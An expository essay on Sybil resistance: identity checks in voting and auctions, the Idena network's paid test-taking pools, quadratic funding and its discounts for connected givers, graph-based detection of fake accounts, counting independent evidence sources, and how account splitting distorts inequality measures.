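In a majority vote, the organiser asks people who voted for the leading option to identify themselves, until those identified outnumber the other side's votes. If anyone doesn't respond, the organiser deletes their votes and starts again with the remaining votes. If A leads by 1,000 votes to 100, checking 101 of A's voters is enough.

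Suppose Ann uses three accounts to vote for A in the small election, so A leads by three to two. The organiser asks for identification for each of the three accounts. Ann can provide it for only one, because sending the same details twice would reveal that she holds more than one account. After the organiser deletes the other two, B leads by two to one. Ben and Beth then identify themselves, and B wins.

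The method also works for auctions. In the earlier example, Ann bid 80 for each of two items from separate accounts and beat Ben's bid of 100 for the pair. If the organiser checks both accounts, Ann loses one of them, and Ben's 100 beats her remaining bid of 80.

Conitzer and Yokoo's general condition is that the organiser must check at least two accounts in every group that could belong to one owner and be earning that owner an unfair gain. The owner can always pass a check on one account, but must give up an account if two are checked.

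The closer the result, the more people the organiser has to check. With 501 votes against 499, the organiser has to check 500. Honest voters who miss the request or refuse to give their names also lose their votes. The method also assumes that Ann has nobody to pose as the owners of her other accounts.

Todo, Mouri and colleagues (2012), in *False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms*, doubt that identity checks can stop bidders from using false names. A bidder can ask family or friends who have no interest in the auction to bid on their behalf for a small payment, and each of them has a real name and a real credit card. Between 2019 and 2022, participants in the Idena network paid other people to act for them in this way on a large scale.

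### What happened at Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, set out to give every person one account, one vote and an equal reward. To keep their accounts, all participants had to take a test at the same moment every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two orders, only one of which made sense as a story.

The puzzles kept out programs, and the common starting time kept people from taking the test repeatedly. Ohlhaver and colleagues believe, on only anecdotal evidence, that a few people managed two accounts and very few managed three.

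Idena also made it risky to buy an account. A fifth of each account's earnings stayed locked in it, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money, which ended the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the locked money and end the account right after the sale.

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create accounts throughout their study and that account trading didn't take hold. Some people instead controlled many accounts by having others take the tests. Groups of accounts began sending their earnings to the same address at the same time, and modified versions of the software appeared that hid the secret key from the person taking the test. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to take the tests.

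As the price of Idena's currency fell, an account's reward for each round varied between about $14 and $2. Half an hour's work cost about $1.09 at the estimated median wage in Russia and 36 cents in Indonesia. An operator who paid these wages could profit even when rewards were lowest.

In March 2021, Idena let accounts join openly declared pools. Before then, an operator with 500 accounts had to run 500 nodes (copies of the network's software). A declared pool needed only one node but also had only one vote. Operators accepted this trade-off, and their pools grew.

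On 7 May 2022, the network looked like this:

| Accounts | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Small pools, often families, made up the rest. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In all of them, they found signs that the operator held the members' secret keys, such as many accounts closing one after another and sending their savings to the operator. Counting pools that sent money to each other as one entity left 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the separate entities in the network. Together, these 23 controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

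Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering, a term they reserve for cases where the people taking the tests don't have their keys or don't understand what the keys are for. But operators said they offered a service to willing customers who didn't want to keep a computer running or exchange cryptocurrency. Both arrangements produce the same transactions, so the ledger doesn't show which description is right.

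The case against the operators is circumstantial but fairly strong. After Idena introduced declared pools, people could get these services without handing over a key. Ohlhaver and colleagues found no advertisements for key storage, no lawsuits, and no customer complaints on the community's forums, although several thousand people would have been trusting strangers with all their earnings. Operators with about 14% of the accounts openly said they paid people to take the tests, and an operator in Egypt sent a video of children taking part. None of this shows what each participant understood, so the 40% figure is a much more reliable measure of control than of deception.

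Mikhail Nikulin, one of the study's three researchers, is a founder of Idena, and both he and Paula Berman hold its currency. The third, Puja Ohlhaver, holds none and received no payment for the work. The researchers' ties to Idena gave the study access to private messages from operators. A founder has little reason to exaggerate his project's failure, but Idena had since adopted a new design, which looks better if the old one was beyond repair. The ledger is public, so others can check the transactions.

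The researchers inspected the 31 pools by hand but didn't examine 84 medium-sized pools, many of which they also suspect, so the true share of accounts under outside control may be higher than 40%. The count of 23 entities is less certain, since payments between two pools don't prove they have the same operator.

### One person per account, but not one decision-maker

Idena came close to giving each human one account, but a few operators controlled thousands of the accounts. Like accounts rented by one person, these were Sybil accounts, even though a different person had passed the test for each. A person who gives up control of an account no longer makes its decisions, whether they did so willingly for a wage or were deceived.

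Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish keeping out bots from keeping out "humans acting like programmable bots". They argue that the second task cannot be separated from preventing collusion, and that it is a social problem no technical test can solve.

Proof of personhood raises the price of a second account from the cost of an e-mail address to the cost of hiring a person. Extra accounts are therefore cheapest for those who can recruit where wages are low. At Idena, hiring a person cost less than the reward.

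World ID has had similar trouble. In 2023, sellers on Chinese websites reportedly offered credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and one report put the price at $30. Ohlhaver and colleagues suspect that such sales come before puppeteering. When a system makes accounts hard to sell, an operator can instead pay people to use their accounts as directed. Some cryptographers have proposed that voters prove they have unrestricted use of their own key, so that they can't sell a binding promise about how they will vote. But the proof shows only that somebody has full use of the key, and that person may be the operator.

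Idena limited the damage to its own votes by giving each pool one vote. In 2022, accounts outside the pools used their majority to change the system. An account's influence now grows less than proportionally with the currency it has locked up. As the square-root rule shows, people can then gain influence by splitting their money among accounts, so the new design still depends on limiting how many accounts one owner can control.

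### The case for credentials anyway

The best defence of personhood credentials is that they only have to make Sybil accounts expensive. If every agent on Moltbook needed its own credential, and a credential could be bought for $30, registering a million agents would cost $30 million, and buying that many would probably raise the price. The buyer would also need a million real people, some of whom would tell others about the scheme. For a product rating or a forum poll, where a second vote is worth far less than $30, requiring a credential could stop nearly all Sybil accounts without charging honest users anything.

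Ordinary elections don't guarantee independent decisions either. Some people sell their votes, and others are pressured by employers or relatives. Countries respond with secret ballots and laws against bribery, but they still keep electoral rolls to stop one person from voting many times. On this view, Idena's mistake was to pay cash for every passed test, which gave operators the money to hire people. A credential that only lets its holder post in a forum produces no income to share with a recruiter.

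This defence is convincing where little is at stake for each account, but much weaker for the largest plans, such as using World ID to distribute a basic income or to let the public vote on how to govern AI. Every credential would then carry a regular payment or a share of power, so buyers could afford to pay more for it. A secret ballot doesn't prevent vote buying if the buyer holds the key and casts the vote.

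Issuers can make rented credentials less reliable for buyers by letting people cancel a lost or stolen credential and get a new one. Anyone who rents out a credential could then take it back at any time, so a buyer would have to keep paying or lose it. But this only works if holders know they can take the credential back and have a reason to do so. Starting in December 2020, Idena put notices into its tests to alert people whose accounts others controlled, but few of them ended that control.

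## Counting independent sources instead of accounts

At Idena, a few people controlled many accounts. An organiser who expects this can leave the number of accounts unlimited, look for signs that some accounts depend on each other, and give less weight to those that seem to act together.

### A subsidy that grows with every account

The need for this is easiest to see in quadratic funding, a rule for subsidising public goods, such as free software, that people can use whether or not they pay. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it. People give money to projects they like, and a sponsor adds a subsidy. To find what a project receives, take the square root of each gift, add up the roots, and square the sum. The subsidy is this amount minus the gifts:

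(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

One gift of 100 earns no subsidy, because squaring its square root gives 100 again. If 100 people give 1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project receives 10,000, and the sponsor pays 9,900 of it.

The formula corrects for people ignoring what a project is worth to others. Without a subsidy, people stop giving once another dollar for the project is worth less than a dollar to them. If 100 people value the project equally, that dollar would still be worth 100 dollars to the group. Under quadratic funding, the next dollar from someone who has given c dollars raises the project's funding by S/√c dollars, where S is the sum of the square roots of everyone's contributions. They stop giving when another dollar of funding is worth only √c/S dollars to them. Across all givers, these fractions add up to 1, so giving stops when another dollar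 of funding is worth exactly one dollar to all the givers together.

The calculation assumes that every gift comes from a different person. If Ann sets up a project that pays into her own bank account and splits a gift of 100 to it across 100 accounts, she gets her 100 back plus 9,900 of the sponsor's money.

Sponsors with a limited budget can pay a fraction α of the subsidy. Buterin and colleagues calculate that with α = 0.1, one person posing as 20 people doubles their money, and that fraud takes at least 1/α accounts, here ten, to make a profit. They leave out a term in their formula that passes on most of the gifts. With that term, 20 accounts nearly triple the money, and two are enough to make a profit.

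Different people who try the same trick have a reason to cheat one another. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and split what it receives. By the same simplified calculation, the project gets $1 million, and each member makes $9,000 after subtracting the gift. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801, so the group may break up unless its members can watch each other. If Ann owns all 100 accounts, leaving out one gift saves her $1,000 but reduces her payout by $19,900.

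### Why identity checks are not enough

In "On Collusion", a 2019 essay collected in *Proof of Stake*, Buterin argues that the problem goes far beyond this formula. Suppose a blogger's posts are worth a little to each of 10,000 readers. Each reader gets only a small part of the benefit, so a system that gets readers to support the blogger must let each of them send the blogger a dollar at a personal cost of much less than a dollar. An attacker with 10,000 accounts can then send themselves 10,000 dollars just as cheaply.

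Counting money instead of accounts avoids the Sybil problem, but such a system can't favour 10,000 small supporters without also favouring a rich person who pretends to be 10,000 people. Identity checks don't fully solve the problem, since an attacker could spend $100 paying 10,000 real readers a cent each to direct a dollar each to the attacker, who would receive $10,000.

Buterin concludes that such systems need protection from both fake and bought identities. He would make accounts harder to sell by letting people secretly replace their key, much as cancellable credentials do. This doesn't help if the buyer has held the key from the beginning.

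He makes an exception for systems in which people bet on their own judgement. For example, voters on a post might lose a deposit if a trusted panel later disagrees with them. A second account only doubles the bet, but the system needs a panel that everyone trusts.

### Discounting pairs and groups

Buterin proposes a fix for quadratic funding in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. If you multiply out the square in the formula, the subsidy becomes a sum over pairs of givers. Two accounts that give cᵢ and cⱼ to the same project add 2√(cᵢcⱼ). Ann's 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds 2, for a total subsidy of 9,900.

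The repair pays less for pairs that give a lot to the same projects. For every project that both accounts support, the organiser multiplies the roots of their two gifts, then adds up the results to get a total T. The pair's subsidy shrinks by the factor

M/(M + T),

where M is a number the organiser chooses. With M = 1, each pair of Ann's accounts has T = 1, so the factor is 1/2 and her subsidy falls from 9,900 to 4,950. How much the repair helps depends on how many accounts she uses for her gift of 100:

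| Accounts | Gift from each | Original subsidy | Subsidy with the repair, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 900 | 82 |
| 100 | 1 | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 99,900 | 90,818 |

The repair works well against a few accounts that make large gifts, because no pair can earn more than 2M, however much it gives. Under the original rule, two accounts with enough money could take almost all of a fixed fund. The repair does little against many accounts making tiny gifts, because T is close to zero and the number of pairs is enormous. A smaller M would cut Ann's subsidy further, but it would cut the subsidy of 100 honest strangers by just as much. Buterin suggests using a lower M for accounts with weaker proof that they belong to a unique person, which makes the rule depend on identity checks again.

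Another approach treats a group of connected accounts as one giver. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) introduced several rules that take such connections into account. In the simplest kind of grouping, the organiser adds up the gifts within each group before taking the square roots. If the organiser recognises all of Ann's accounts as one group, their gifts count as a single gift of 100 and earn no subsidy, but they earn a subsidy of 900 if she can pass them off as ten unrelated groups giving 10 each.

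Under simple grouping, someone who belongs to two groups can count as two givers. Combining grouping with discounts for pairs prevents this, and a group's subsidy then grows no faster than the square root of what the group gives. The proof assumes that the organiser knows who belongs to which group.

According to Miller's *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin used ordinary quadratic funding from 2018 to 2023, then switched to a version that discounts connected givers. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that 89% of the platform had adopted the new version, which had distributed over $4 million and produced better results than the original rule in the paper's simulations. The adoption figures show that people running real funding rounds were willing to use the new rule, but they don't measure how much fraud it prevented.

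### Finding fake accounts from their links

An organiser has to find connected accounts before discounting them. One method uses a map of who knows or trusts whom. Like the maximum-flow score that limited Ann's reputation, it relies on Ann being able to link her own accounts freely but needing other people's agreement to link to theirs.

Suppose 1,000 real accounts have 20 links each, and only ten of these 20,000 links lead to Ann's 10,000 fakes. A walk starts at a random real account and follows ten random links in a row. Each step has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of crossing from a real account to a fake one, so the walk reaches Ann's accounts at most about 0.5% of the time. Her 10,000 accounts share those few visits, and opening another 10,000 wouldn't attract more. An organiser who repeats the walk many times can therefore give less weight to the accounts it rarely reaches.

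The method works only if real people are careful about their links. With 1,000 links to real accounts instead of ten, Ann would receive up to 40% of the walks. She might get that many links on a site where people accept every request because they want followers, or by buying accounts that real people have used for years.

The method also assumes that real accounts are well connected to each other. A remote village whose residents mostly know one another, with only ten links to the outside, looks the same on the map as Ann's accounts. The organiser can avoid mistaking the villagers for fake accounts by also starting some walks in the village, but must already know that somebody there is real.

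### Separate accounts, shared evidence

So far, the aim has been to find out how many people want something. For a question of fact, the number of separate observations matters more than the number of people. Ann might measure a river in two places and report each result from a different account. Those are two observations, even though she owns both accounts. If Ben and Beth each repeat the same newspaper article, they provide only one source between them.

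Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds nothing to what the earlier reports have already revealed about the question. In symbols,

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where Θ is the unknown fact, R is the set of earlier reports, Z is the new report, and I is the amount of information that Z adds about Θ for someone who already knows R. It makes no difference who wrote the report, how they worded it or whether they meant to mislead.

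Bara proves that the reports alone can't settle how much evidence there is. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at first, and a source that is right 70% of the time. After one "yes", the chance that the answer is yes is 70%. Now a second account also reports "yes". If it copied the first, the chance is still 70%. If it made its own observation and is equally reliable, the chance is

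0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The two reports are identical in both cases, so a fixed rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases. This applies to any method of comparing texts, however sophisticated. Similarity can still be a useful clue where people usually copy word for word.

The same limit applies to clone-robust aggregation, which Bara attributes to Berriaud and Wattenhofer. Their methods stop duplicate or nearly identical reports from gaining influence through their number. If four accounts report a temperature of 10 degrees and one reports 20, the plain average is 12, while counting the identical reports once gives 15. Counting them once is sensible if one person sent all four, but it discards good evidence if four people each read their own thermometer.

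Bara's remedy is to record where each report came from and to estimate how strongly reports with a common source depend on each other. Counting all reports from one source as a single report would go too far, because a second reader may notice something the first one missed. Suppose a document contains an error with variance σ², and each reader independently adds an error with variance ν². The average of m readers' reports then has an error variance of

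σ² + ν²/m.

When many readers report on the same document, adding readers averages out their individual errors but does not reduce the error in the document itself. If the two kinds of error have equal variance, 32 readers of one document provide less information than two readers who each read a different, independent document.

AI agents that run on the same model can also make similar reading mistakes, which further lowers the value of extra readers. Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated companies' revenue from invented memos. From the measured errors, one can calculate that 32 reports on the same memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports. The 32 reports would have been worth 2.8 if the model's reading mistakes had been independent.

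Treating the reports as independent made the estimates severely overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 94% of the time with one report and only 26% with 32. A method that accounted for the common source kept this figure between 85% and 94%. Bara then also allowed for similar reading mistakes, which raised it to at least 94%. He tested this correction after seeing the simpler method fall short, but he estimated its settings from separate data. With 16 reports on 16 independent memos, treating the reports as independent worked as well as tracking their sources.

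Another test examined whether software could recognise common sources by grouping similar explanations. Changing the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while using four sources instead of one changed it by only 0.04. However, Bara had replaced the model's own explanations with standard texts that contained no information about the memo, so grouping by text could hardly have found the sources. The test confirms that wording can mislead such software, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

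Records of where reports came from have limits too. Two documents with different authors may both rely on a third that nobody recorded. A model asked only to paraphrase a report may add something it learned in training, so its version can contain new evidence. If independent reports count for more, participants have a reason to hide that their reports share a source.

### Owners and sources on Moltbook

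On Moltbook, the numbers of agents, owners and independent sources could differ widely. Wiz could count the owners behind the agents because the site's database listed owners separately. Moltbook could also have counted owners instead of agents, but ordinary visitors had no such list. If the site had used quadratic funding, an owner with 88 agents, the average, could have had each agent give 1 unit of money to a project and earned the project a subsidy of 7,656 units. Grouping accounts by owner would have reduced the subsidy to zero.

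But the owner records don't necessarily show who wrote a post. Moltbook didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz also found that the database exposed every agent's secret key, so anyone who found the keys could have posted under any agent's name. Outsiders could also edit existing posts. And grouping by owner would count one person twice if they had registered under two e-mail addresses.

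Even a perfect list of owners wouldn't show how much evidence supports a claim on the site. If 88 agents with 88 different owners read the same post and repeat it, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original post. But one owner's 88 agents could add a lot if each had examined different data.

### Measuring inequality among accounts

Hidden ownership also makes statistics about pseudonymous systems unreliable, even if nobody tries to manipulate them. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) studies measures of economic inequality. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same wealth and close to 1 if one member of a large population has everything.

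A Gini coefficient calculated from accounts instead of people can be too high or too low. If Ann and Ben each have 10 in one account, the coefficient is 0. If Ben then moves 1 to a second account, the accounts hold 10, 9 and 1, and the coefficient rises to 0.30, although neither person is richer or poorer. Splitting wealth can also hide inequality. If Ann has 18 and Ben has 2, the coefficient is 0.40, but if Ann divides her money equally among nine accounts, all ten accounts hold 2 and the coefficient falls to 0.

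A different formula doesn't solve the problem. Economists usually expect an inequality measure to satisfy the transfer principle, under which measured inequality must fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. Yaish and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy this principle and also give the same result however people split their wealth among accounts.

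Suppose one person owns everything. Two accounts with 90% and 10% of the wealth must get the same score as two accounts with half each, because in either case both accounts could belong to that person. But moving from the first split to the second transfers wealth from a richer account to a poorer one, so the transfer principle requires the second split to have a lower score.

Splitting can affect any measure except one that depends only on total wealth. Such a measure gives the same score to two people with 10 each as to one with 19 and another with 1, so it is useless for comparing the two distributions.

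Without information about who owns the accounts, Bitcoin's reported Gini coefficient of 0.88 can't support some commentators' claim that Bitcoin is more unequal than any country. Researchers have tried to group blockchain accounts by likely owner before measuring inequality, but they rarely have data on confirmed owners to check the groups against.

### Honest groups and disguised accounts

Discounting accounts that act alike also penalises independent people who agree. In the discussion of *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, one reader worried about a large group of people who independently support every climate project. Buterin replied that the rule applies to each funding period separately, so the penalty doesn't build up over the years. He conceded that it disadvantages people with strong preferences. But he thinks close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have ways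 to cooperate, such as social pressure. He also thinks money achieves more when it brings together people who normally disagree.

This is a good answer for a family or a company, whose members can agree among themselves to pay for something, but a much weaker one for strangers who share a cause. If 100 strangers each give 10 to one project, the original rule adds 99,000, and the repaired rule with M = 1 adds only 9,000. The strangers lose the rest even though they have no other way to coordinate. The argument also doesn't apply to elections, where every member of a close community has their own stake in the result, or to questions of fact, where two neighbours who each saw a fire are two witnesses even if they agree about everything else.

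The other main objection is that owners can make their accounts look unrelated. A participant in the same discussion described two conspirators who never support the same project but each persuade outsiders to give to a sham one. The pairwise discount hardly affects them. Buterin accepted this and doubted that any funding rule could tell a useful project from one that had fooled its supporters. He suggested refunding people whose choices still look good after several years, which would reward careful giving.

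AI can give each of one owner's accounts its own writing style and interests, and Yaish and colleagues point out that cryptography can make it impossible to trace the accounts to a common owner. Honest groups have no reason to hide their connections, so the discount for connected accounts may fall mainly on them once people know how it works.

For evidence, Bara suggests that participants could use cryptography to prove that their sources don't overlap without revealing them. A journalist could then show that two reports came from different informants without identifying either. But the proof would cover only the sources each participant had declared, and how to give participants a reason to declare them honestly is still an open problem.

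A discount can still deter owners if a convincing disguise costs more than it earns. Under simple grouping, Ann's gift of 100 earns another 100 in subsidy for each additional group she invents, so inventing a group isn't worthwhile if it costs more than 100. But if she gives 10,000, each additional group earns her 10,000. The organiser therefore also has to limit the size of gifts or cap what each pair of groups can earn.
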